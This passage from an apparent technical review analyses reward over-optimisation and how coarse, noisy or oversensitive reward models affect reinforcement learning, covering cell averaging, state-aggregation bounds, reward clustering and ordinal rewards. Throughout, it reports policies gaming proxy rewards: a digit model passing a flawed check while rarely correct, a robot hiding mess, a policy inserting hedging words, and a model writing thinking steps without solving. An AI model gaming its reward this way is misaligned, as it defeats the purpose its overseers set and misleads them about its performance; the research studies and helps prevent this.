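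$$\frac{d}{dt}\big[p(1-q)\big]=(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot marks a rate of change. The first term is the gain from passing more often, and the second is the loss from passing with wrong responses more often. With exact, continuous updates, the proxy and true rewards move in opposite directions during training if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some point.

Moya and colleagues trained simple simulated policies from three starting points. When 10% of passing responses were wrong at the start, correctness and reward both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The true and proxy rewards rank some policies differently in all three cases, but only the 30% and 50% runs reached a point where correctness fell as the proxy reward rose.

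They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a check that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After training, 99.4% of responses passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

A check's overall error rate would not have predicted this. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which wrong answers die out as long as the check accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The digit model first learned from examples that were 30% correct, 30% wrong but passing, and 40% failing. If its starting policy matched this mixture, the check accepted all correct answers and about 43% of wrong ones, so wrong answers should have died out. But that prediction assumes the same acceptance rate for every wrong answer, and answers that copy the hint always pass.

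*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise finds in controlled experiments that overall error rates are poor predictors of the effects of systematic errors. But faulty checks don't always cause a decline. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested weak but realistic test suites and found no growth in the share of reward going to wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, concludes that the harm depends less on how common an error is than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. It calls the evidence strong, but only in a narrow set of settings.

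### Errors that are harmless or helpful

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ask which errors in a proxy hinder training. They study *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy in the direction that raises its expected reward. Their theory covers a single prompt with finitely many outputs and exact updates.

They call an error *benign* if it barely affects training. One example is an output whose wrong score is still below the policy's average score at the start. Training generally makes such an output rarer, so its exact score matters little unless it is actually the best output. Many errors in low-scoring cells are therefore harmless. This reasoning doesn't cover hidden mess, which scores 0.9, above the reference policy's average of 0.45.

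An error is also benign if the output is rare enough at the start, but this guarantee holds only for a fixed amount of training, so it doesn't justify optimising without limit. The starting probability the theorem permits shrinks exponentially with training time. In the simplest version of the setting, the output must start about 22,000 times rarer for each extra unit of time.

Some reward errors even help training. Suppose the best output has reward 1 but is rare, a mediocre output has reward 0.8 and is common, and every other output has reward −1. Each output's update is proportional to its current probability, so the mediocre output gains probability first. Once it dominates, updates become tiny and training stalls. Wrongly scoring the mediocre output as −1 avoids this delay, which can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

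Giving different outputs the same reward can help in the same way. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to satisfy two constraints in each response. One reward gave half a point per constraint, and a coarser one gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model could learn only that one with partial credit but both with the coarser reward. In other runs with unequal constraints, partial credit worked and the coarser reward failed.

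The analysis answers part of the objection to hackability by showing that an error can reverse the ranking of some policies without harming training, and can slow training even when it reverses no ranking. But a high score for a bad output is still harmful under this analysis, and a cell average gives such scores to bad outputs in a mostly good cell.

The harm is also still hard to predict in practice. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and used a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. They then adjusted the standard accuracy measure to ignore errors that, according to their theory, are unlikely to do harm. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than standard accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

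## How does the size of the groups change over-optimisation?

A coarse reward is nearly safe when the members of each cell have nearly equal true rewards. Large cells can mislead training by hiding differences between their members' true rewards. Smaller cells hide fewer differences, but each contains fewer labels from evaluators, so its average is a noisier estimate. A policy trained to maximise the score then tends to end up in a cell whose average is too high by chance.

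### Hidden differences and estimation error

Suppose evaluators provide 10,000 labels, each equal to the true reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The behaviours' true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the designers divide this range into K groups of equal width. Two behaviours in the same group then differ in true reward by at most 1/K. Each group gets 10,000/K labels, so the typical error in its average is √(K/10,000).

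The largest of K errors is bigger than a typical one. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the standard result that the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution grows as √(2 ln K). The largest overestimate is therefore roughly √(2K ln K / 10,000).

| Cells (K) | Labels per cell | Cell width | Largest estimation error | Sum |
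|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The sum is lowest at about 16 cells. With a hundred times as many labels, the best number of cells is about 67, so it grows much more slowly than the amount of data. More labels reduce the estimation error for any given partition, but they don't reduce the differences within a cell.

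These figures are rough and mostly pessimistic. They assume independent, normally distributed errors and an equal number of labels in every cell. The width is the gap between the best and worst members, although the average lies halfway between them. The formula for the maximum also gives too high a value when there are few cells. Above all, the sum assumes the policy always chooses the most overestimated cell, when real differences between cells also influence its choice.

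*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that takes real differences into account. The *winner's curse* is the tendency of an option chosen for its high estimate to be worse than the estimate. If σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, the top-scoring option's expected overstatement is

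$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa.$$

If the cells' true rewards were normally distributed with the same variance as in the illustration, the overstatement would be about 0.08 with 100 cells and 0.76 with 1,000. Both are smaller than the figures in the table, but the overstatement is still substantial when cells are very small.

The illustration is too optimistic in sorting behaviours by true reward, which guarantees that the behaviours in each cell become more alike as the number of cells grows. Real partitions depend on what a reward model can detect, so even a very small cell may contain both excellent and terrible behaviour.

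### When estimation error makes true reward fall

A score can be far too high without causing over-optimisation. When true reward and noise are independent and normally distributed, as in the case that Gao and colleagues analyse, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, this many points of true reward:

$$\frac{\text{Var(true reward)}}{\text{Var(true reward)}+\text{Var(noise)}}.$$

This share, which equals h² above, is about 0.45 with 1,000 cells. More than half of any apparent gain is therefore illusory, but cells with higher scores are still better on average.

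The result depends on every cell's score being equally noisy. In practice, evaluators label what the reference policy produces, so common behaviours get many labels and rare ones get few. Suppose true reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across cells, and the noise in each label has a standard deviation of 3. Half of the cells have 900 labels each and the other half have one each. Among cells that score 1, the expected true reward is about 0.70. It rises to 0.82 among cells that score 2, then falls to 0.41 among cells that score 4, because nearly all of these have only one label.

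Unequal label counts can therefore cause over-optimisation without any hidden differences. In this example, expected true reward rises again at much higher scores. A faulty proxy doesn't always produce the familiar rise and fall. Wahi cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who find that true reward can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve, depending on the conditions.

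Designers can detect pure estimation error by collecting a second set of labels on the reference policy's behaviour, since a cell whose average was too high by chance is unlikely to come out as high again. This check would not detect hidden mess in the tidying example, because the second set would give the same average of 0.9. To find it, evaluators would need to inspect rooms tidied by the trained policy and look where it hides things.

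Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) make a similar distinction in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They study organisations that fit a model to past outcomes, use it to choose a policy, and then use a model to estimate how well that policy will do. Fitting a separate model for the final estimate removes the bias from random noise, but not bias that both models share.

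They prove this with an example that has unlimited, noiseless data. A treatment can have any strength from 0 to 1. Its benefit rises in a straight line until the strength is almost 1, then drops steeply to zero. A straight line fitted to these data is accurate nearly everywhere, but it predicts the most benefit at full strength, where the real benefit is zero. If the drop starts at 0.99, the line predicts 99.5% of the maximum benefit at full strength, although its mean squared error is only about 0.3% of the squared maximum.

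In a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, Bastani and colleagues made it impossible for any policy to beat random assignment, but the standard method of evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60%. The optimiser exploits the simulation's predictive models as it would exploit cell averages, by moving towards a region that contributed little to the average error.

### When splitting a cell does not help

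Splitting a cell can increase the reward for hacking. Suppose the tidying robot's evaluator notices that some rooms smell of polish, and the designers split the "no visible mess" cell by whether the room has that smell.

| Cell | Share of all rooms | Hidden mess within the cell | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible mess, smell of polish | 20% | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| No visible mess, no smell | 30% | 8% | 0.84 |
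| Visible mess | 50% | 0% | 0 |

The weighted average of the first two scores is still 0.9. The mean squared prediction error on the reference policy's rooms falls from 0.095 to about 0.092. With exact averages, no split can raise this error, because each new cell's average predicts at least as well as the old score.

But the robot can also hide the mess and spray polish, which earns 0.99 every time even though the outcome is worth −1. If it cleans honestly and uses polish, it succeeds 70% of the time and earns 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.693 on average. Hiding now earns 0.297 more than honest cleaning, compared with 0.27 more before the split, so the better predictor gives the robot slightly more incentive to hide the mess.

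The split would fail even if only honest cleaning could produce the smell, because hiding would then earn 0.84, still more than 0.693. For honest cleaning to earn more, over 15% of the tidy-looking rooms without a smell would have to contain hidden mess. A split on whether the cupboards are full of rubbish would do much better, because it separates the two behaviours directly.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found a similar result in experiments with simulated robots. They trained reward models on comparisons between the robots' trajectories, then trained new policies on the learned rewards. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The true reward depended on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received irrelevant features, such as joint angles and speeds.

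The reward model predicted 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. A policy trained on the true reward reached the target 83% of the time, but the policy trained on the reward model reached it only 10% of the time. Instead, it folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and by spinning, the policy reached speeds far beyond any in that data. The policy's performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features the researchers left in.

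The parallel with polish is imperfect because spinning was largely new behaviour, whereas the polish example needs only a change in how often behaviours occur. Removing the irrelevant features also slightly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons, whereas in the tidying example adding polish improves it. However, Tien and colleagues found that accuracy predicted policy performance poorly across their experiments. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

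The same study removed a relevant feature from the reward model's input in a task where a robot feeds a person. Without information about whether food was on the spoon, the trained policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so the failure came from the reward model's missing input.

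Which distinctions the reward model makes therefore matters more than how many it makes. In a third task, scratching an itch, the reward model failed even with perfect preferences and all the relevant low-level information. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added one feature recording whether the robot had scratched successfully.

### Guarantees from state aggregation

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long studied a related problem called *state aggregation*. They merge the states of a large environment into cells so that an agent can plan or learn more efficiently. Their theorems bound the resulting loss in performance, and the bounds depend mainly on how much the members of a cell differ and how far ahead the agent looks.

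Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, give each cell the average reward and average transition probabilities of its members. They define a distance between states that combines the difference in reward, weighted by a constant c, with the difference in where actions lead. If every cell contains only states within distance ε of a central state, then the best achievable value from a cell differs from that of any member by at most

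$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{c(1-\gamma)},$$

where the discount factor γ must not exceed the weight on transitions. A common choice is c = 1−γ, which makes the bound 2ε/(1−γ)². In their tests on a small grid, the bound became looser as γ increased.

That result concerns predicted values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, bound the loss from acting on the merged problem. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and, for every action, the members of a cell have values within ε of one another, assuming the best choices afterwards. The best policy for the merged problem then loses at most

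$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This holds for any weighting of the members in the cell average. The bound is 2ε when γ is zero and 800ε when γ is 0.95. In the second case no policy can earn more than 20 in total, so the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.025. When the members are similar only in their immediate rewards and transitions, the bound is larger, with (1−γ)³ in the denominator and a factor that grows with the number of states.

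Actual losses depend on the task. Abel and colleagues merged states more and more aggressively in several small environments. In a taxi-driving task, performance held up at first and then dropped suddenly once merging removed information the taxi needed to reach its goal. In a randomly generated environment with many good policies, performance declined gradually.

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States*, prove a bound that contains both errors from the 10,000-label illustration. Their agent learns over T episodes of H steps each, with K cells. Here ε is the largest difference between the best achievable values of two state-action pairs in a cell. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss per episode is at most

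$$\sqrt{\frac{H^5K}{T}}+\varepsilon H.$$

The first term is estimation error, which grows with the number of cells and vanishes with enough experience. The second comes from differences within cells and remains however long the agent learns. This second term is a loss of about ε per step, whereas many other algorithms can lose about εH per step.

Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) find a similar trade-off in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. For a fixed amount of training, their bound on the loss in new tasks falls and then rises as the number of cells grows. To derive the bound, they assume that the visit frequencies of the cells are drawn at random for each experiment.

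Another of their results is closer to the problem of within-cell shifts. It averages errors weighted by how often a policy visits each state, instead of using the largest error in any cell. The loss is small if this average is small under both the best policy and the policy learned from the merged problem. A small average under the policy that collected the data is not enough. For the original tidying reward model, the mean absolute error is about 0.095 under the reference policy but 1.9 under a policy that always hides the mess.

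These bounds assume that the members of each cell are similar, so they give little protection when a reward model puts clean rooms and hidden messes in the same cell, whatever the discount factor.

In state aggregation, the agent's policy is usually coarse too. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2026) requires the same action probabilities in every state of a cell. Its bound, (2ε + δ)/(1−γ), has separate terms for the variation in value within cells (ε) and the loss from sharing actions (δ). In one example, an agent stalls in a grid because nearby states need different moves but share the same probabilities.

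A language model or robot trained on a coarse reward doesn't have to take the same action throughout a cell. It can distinguish a correct patch from a hard-coded one, or a clean room from a hidden mess, and act differently in each case, even when its reward model can't distinguish them. Requiring the same action throughout a cell would limit this, but Hutter's two-state example shows that averages can mislead even an agent that treats merged states alike.

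The source of the reward also differs. Dong and colleagues' agent keeps receiving true rewards as it learns, so if it began hiding mess, it would receive −1 each time and its estimate for that cell would fall. A frozen reward model would keep giving that behaviour 0.9.

### Scaling with reward-model size and data

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation vary the reward model's size and training data rather than the groups it scores. Gao and colleagues made the first of these measurements in 2022, using GPT-3 series language models. Their gold reward model, which stood in for human judgement, had 6 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion.

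Larger proxies gave better gold scores after optimisation. In the curve for choosing the best of n responses, d(α − βd), both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In the reinforcement-learning curve, α could stay the same for all sizes while β changed. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000.

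More data also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but its effects on α and β were less regular. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement. This fits the idea that estimation error limits proxies trained on small datasets, since repetition adds no new information about which responses are better.

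The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

Aouad and colleagues revisited these results in 2026 to find out how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, N. In their theory, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of responses are relevant to any given prompt. If B is the largest KL divergence allowed, the expected gain over the starting policy is at most

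$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{B,\ \ln(1+2pN)\}}.$$

The data term arises because N comparisons involve at most 2N responses and give no information about the rest. Even with perfect knowledge of the relevant responses among these, a policy could do no better than the best of about 2pN random draws. The square root of a logarithm appears for the same reason as in the 10,000-label illustration, but here it limits the real gain rather than describing an overestimate.

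The formula implies sharply diminishing returns from adding comparisons. Raising N from 600 to 300,000 increases √(ln N) by only about 40%. The formula also suggests that the KL divergence should grow with ln N, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. A smaller increase would waste information, and a larger one would risk over-optimisation.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each achieved when choosing among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(ln N) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √N and 57.1% for N.

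A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence for the square root is stronger for the two larger proxies. The pattern held both for an idealised form of reinforcement learning and for choosing the best response, but the researchers did not train policies or use human preferences.

The theory explains the ceiling on true reward better than it explains the fall. Its ideal proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, and the policy has no other information about reward. Under these assumptions the expected true and proxy rewards are always equal, so optimising harder can never lower the expected true reward. This guarantee doesn't apply to the hiding robot, because the reward model ignores how the room came to look tidy, and hiding the mess is easier than cleaning it up but worse.

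Neither study directly varies how behaviours are grouped. A larger reward model may draw finer distinctions, but it may also learn more from the same labels, so we can't isolate the effect of smaller groups from its better results. Similarly, training on more comparisons reduces estimation error whether or not it changes which responses the model can tell apart.

Direct comparisons are rare. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) varied the number of reward levels when training a 3-billion-parameter model to locate items on a computer screen. Average benchmark scores were 65.1 with two levels, 65.2 with four or six, and 64.8 with eight. This suggests that finer rewards made little difference in this task. But the experiment did not track true reward as optimisation increased, so it can't show whether the number of levels affects when over-optimisation begins. That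 question also matters for the deliberate merging of scores by Viswanathan and colleagues.

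## Can a reward model draw distinctions that are too fine?

Finer rewards had little effect in the screen-location task. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that finer rewards can do harm, because many differences between a reward model's scores don't reflect differences in quality. A policy can learn to produce whichever of two equally good answers scores higher, and it may sacrifice quality to do so.

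### Unequal scores for equal answers

One example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Several players won titles that year, so the prompt has more than one equally good answer. The table shows how two reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, scored seven names. The models use different scales.

| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 0.084 |
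| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the women's doubles together, but Skywork V1 scored them 6.5 points apart. It also scored Farah, who won the men's doubles with Cabal, lower than Sock, who did not win a title.

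Viswanathan and colleagues measure two abilities separately. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher by more than a tolerance ε. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other. If r is the score and R the true reward,

$$D(\varepsilon)=P\big(r(a)>r(b)+\varepsilon \mid R(a)>R(b)\big),\qquad \text{Spec}(\varepsilon)=P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\varepsilon \mid R(a)=R(b)\big).$$

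At a tolerance of three points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83% on the Wimbledon prompt but a specificity of only 25%, so its *oversensitivity* (one minus specificity) is 75%.

Standard benchmarks mostly measure discriminative ability, usually by testing whether a model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The best reward models agree with human annotators 94% of the time on RewardBench and 84% on its successor, RewardBench 2. Cases with equally good answers count for only a sixteenth of the RewardBench 2 score.

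### How a perfect ranking can mislead training

A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and still be highly oversensitive. Viswanathan and colleagues prove this for a true reward that takes whole-number levels and a score of the form

$$r(y)=s\,R(y)+d+\eta(y),\qquad |\eta(y)|<s/2,$$

where s and d are constants and η is the model's error. A better response has a lead of at least s before errors. Two errors can differ by less than s, so they never reverse the order. But equally good responses get the same score only if their errors are identical, which has probability zero if the errors are spread evenly over their range. At zero tolerance, discriminative ability is therefore 100% and specificity is zero.

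A larger tolerance ε raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. With ε measured in units of s, discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). Their average never exceeds 5/6. If there are only two levels of quality, replacing the scores with a single cut-off halfway between the levels makes both 100%.

Errors this small can do harm even when every good answer still outscores every bad one. The same response always gets the same error, and if the error depends on something simple, such as style, a policy can learn to exploit it.

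Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reward model adds 0.4 for hedged wording and subtracts 0.4 for plain wording. Every right answer scores at least 0.6 and every wrong one at most 0.4, so the reward model ranks right answers above wrong ones. But a policy that writes plainly and is right 60% of the time averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while a policy that hedges and is right 30% of the time averages 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the less accurate policy ranks higher. Skalse and colleagues describe the same effect of randomising. If scores above 0.5 are replaced with 1 and the rest with 0, the policies average 0.6 and 0.3, and the more accurate one ranks higher.

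Some training algorithms also magnify small differences. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses score 0.500 and half score 0.501, the results are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this effect in groups where every attempt at a task fails and the attempts differ only in a tiny secondary reward. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) cites earlier work that calls such signals "illusory advantages".

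### Reward clustering

Viswanathan and colleagues' remedy, *reward clustering*, merges similar scores within a batch of responses to the same prompt. It runs during training and doesn't require retraining the reward model.

The reward model scores each response as usual. It then scores each one four more times with *dropout*, which randomly switches off a small part of the network (here with probability 2%). The spread of these scores gives an estimated variance, $\hat\sigma^2$. Treating scores as independent and normally distributed, the method calculates the probability that two of them lie within a chosen distance Δ:

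$$P(|r_i-r_j|<\Delta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-m}{v}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-m}{v}\right),\qquad v=\sqrt{\hat\sigma_i^2+\hat\sigma_j^2}.$$

Here m is the gap between the two scores and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Two responses count as equivalent if this probability exceeds a threshold p*.

Each response starts in its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the closest clusters, as long as every pair of responses in the merged cluster counts as equivalent. It then orders the clusters by mean score and gives each response its cluster's whole-number rank as a reward, which discards the size of the gaps between clusters.

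For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and p* is 0.8. Suppose each Wimbledon score has a standard deviation of 2. Djokovic and Hsieh are 6.9 points apart, so the probability that their true scores differ by less than Δ is 86%, and they count as equivalent. With a standard deviation of 3, the probability would be 77%, and they would not count as equivalent. When p* is above one half, uncertainty can prevent a merge but can't cause one, so scores more than Δ apart never merge.

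With a standard deviation of 2, the seven names form two clusters. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh correctly tie at the top. Cabal and Farah also won, but they tie with Sock and Hingis, who didn't. Farah no longer scores below Sock, but Cabal's correct lead of 3.4 points disappears.

Clustering also can't separate responses that the reward model scores alike. If clean rooms and hidden messes both score 0.9, they stay in the same cluster.

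The extra dropout passes increased GRPO's running time by 15%, reducing throughput from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute. Varying the number of passes from 3 to 12 had almost no effect on cluster quality.

### Results of clustering

Viswanathan and colleagues first tested four reward models on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, whose prompts can have several correct answers. They treated all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all incorrect ones as equally bad. They set the tolerance at a tenth of the spread of each prompt's scores.

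| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

The average of the two measures rose for every model, but GRM lost over 14 points of discriminative ability. The benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to outscore every incorrect one, fell from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM and from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1. This measure is strict, since one tie can make a model fail a whole prompt, but each such tie puts a good answer and a bad one in the same group, which is how the averaging problem begins.

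The theory involves the same trade-off. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, with two quality levels and normally distributed errors, a midpoint cut-off improves the average of discriminative ability and specificity at every tolerance smaller than the gap between levels. If that gap is twice the standard deviation of the errors, raw scores rank 92% of right-wrong pairs correctly and reverse 8%. The cut-off ranks 71% correctly, reverses 2.5% and ties 27%. Whether this is better depends on how much the ties harm training, which the average doesn't measure.

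The second experiment tested whether clustering prevents a policy from exploiting style. The researchers built a dataset of paired responses. Most pairs differed only in whether the response followed the instructions, and the rest differed only in whether it used hedging words such as "possibly". They trained reward models on mixtures with 10% and 20% hedging pairs, then trained policies on the reward models' scores.

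Policies trained on raw scores at first followed instructions better, then got worse. With 20% hedging pairs, they used more hedging words and did the task less well. One such policy repeatedly inserted "possibly" when answering a riddle about a casino, while a policy trained on clustered scores gave a sensible answer and kept giving it. Clustering allowed some hedging but preserved performance on the task. Clipping the most extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with 10% hedging pairs but very badly with 20%.

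This experiment favours clustering, because the researchers knew that hedging was irrelevant and gave it only a minor influence on the reward model. For a more realistic test, they used GRPO to train the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mixed prompts with the four existing reward models. They tried two strengths of KL penalty and ran each setting three times. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the difference was within one standard deviation in the other 14.

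On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the model scored 47.2 before training. With ArmoRM and the weaker penalty, the average after training was 19.1 with raw scores and 38.0 with clustering, so clustering reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average was 51.6 with raw scores and 33.4 with clustering. In one run, the model had begun answering examples in the prompt instead of the question. The paper doesn't count the lower score with clustering as a significant decline because the three runs varied so much, but three runs are too few to rule out a real one.

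All the training runs used the same base model and algorithm. Viswanathan and colleagues also acknowledge that merging scores may slow learning and so lower the best performance a model reaches.

### Which differences are safe to merge?

Merging is safe when the members of a group are equally good and their scores differ for irrelevant reasons. In the tidying example, if two rooms are equally tidy but one scores higher because it smells of polish, merging their scores removes any reason to spray polish.

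Merging two outcomes creates the averaging problem when their scores reflect a real difference, even if the scores understate it. Suppose a reward model gives clean rooms 1 and hidden messes 0.6, which is far too high. Honest cleaning succeeds 70% of the time and earns 0.7 on average, while hiding always succeeds and earns 0.6, so training favours cleaning. If 5% of tidy-looking rooms contain hidden mess, merging the two outcomes gives both a score of 0.98. Cleaning then earns 0.686 on average and hiding earns 0.98, so training favours hiding.

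The size of a score gap doesn't show which case applies. Skywork V1 scored the Djokovic and Cabal answers 14.1 points apart, although they are equally correct. The Farah and Sock answers differ in correctness but scored only half a point apart.

Coarser scores also give the model less to learn from. When every response in a GRPO group gets the same score, the group produces no update. *PAPO* (2026) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with pass-or-fail rewards, the share of samples with no signal rose from about 40% to 69% as accuracy levelled off. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends graded rewards for hard problems because they distinguish near misses from complete failures. It adds that graded rewards are safer the closer they are to the actual goal. Partial credit for the number of tests passed, for instance, can encourage a model to exploit weak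 tests.

The best number of levels probably depends on how reliable the distinctions between them are. *CoRPO* (2025) compared ratings from 0 to 10 with a scale of −2, −1, 1 and 2. On tasks like those in training, the coarser scale raised the average score over 16 attempts from 0.37 to 0.56, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 85% to 83%. The scales also differ in spacing, so the number of levels may not be the only cause.

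### Learning ties from evaluators

Evaluators can report how much better one response is than another, or that the two are about equal, which gives information that score gaps lack. Models that learn from such ordered labels are called *ordinal reward models*. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) treats the usual choice between two responses as the special case with two levels.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their model gives each response a score and learns thresholds that divide the possible score differences into seven bands. If the middle band runs from −ζ to ζ, the probability that an evaluator calls two responses about equal is

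$$\sigma(\zeta-s)-\sigma(-\zeta-s),$$

where s is now the difference between their scores and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. With ζ = 1, this probability is 46% when the scores are equal and 10% when they are three points apart. Labels of "about equal" therefore pull scores together during training.

In one comparison, this method made 282 ranking errors on RewardBench, against 433 for a standard Bradley-Terry model. When it ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap was 0.501 points, compared with 3.827 for the Bradley-Terry model. The smaller gap is harder to interpret than the fewer errors, because each model has its own scale and GRPO would rescale the scores anyway.

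Afsharrad and colleagues also tried adding thresholds to reward models after ordinary training. The best of these models predicted the strength of a preference to within one level 48.7% of the time, compared with 72.5% when the model learned scores and thresholds together. This suggests that ordinary training loses some information about ties that later processing, such as clustering, may not recover.

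Ordinal reward models apply their thresholds to the difference between two responses' scores, although Viswanathan and colleagues describe them as structurally identical to discretised models. Each response keeps a continuous score, so a policy trained directly on the scores can still exploit tiny differences. The same is true of *WildReward* (2026), which learns from four levels of user satisfaction but outputs the expected level, and this can be a fraction.

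Judgements of "about equal" don't automatically define cells either. In the Wimbledon clusters, Hsieh's score was close enough to both Djokovic's and Cabal's to count as equivalent to each, but Djokovic's and Cabal's scores were too far apart for them to share a cluster. Any partition of these players therefore has to separate a pair that counts as equal or group a pair that doesn't. Afsharrad and colleagues measured how well reward models predict judgements, so their results don't show whether ordinal labels reduce over-optimisation.

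### More frequent scores

Process rewards are finer-grained than outcome rewards because they score each step. This gives the policy more information about where it went wrong, but the way the step scores are combined can create a new way to exploit the reward.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward model that scored each step. The standard method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, which may be discounted. They instead credited each step up to the worst one with the worst step's score, and gave later steps no credit. In practice they used a smooth approximation that gives low scores much more weight.

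Suppose a response has three steps of preliminary thinking, which score well, and three steps of a flawed solution.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Thinking 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Thinking 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Solution 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Solution 2 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Solution 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

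If training subtracts no baseline, the sum makes thinking more likely and solving less likely. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained with the sum learned to write thinking steps without solving the problem. Using the minimum instead discourages every step that led to the mistake and removes the benefit of adding high-scoring steps.

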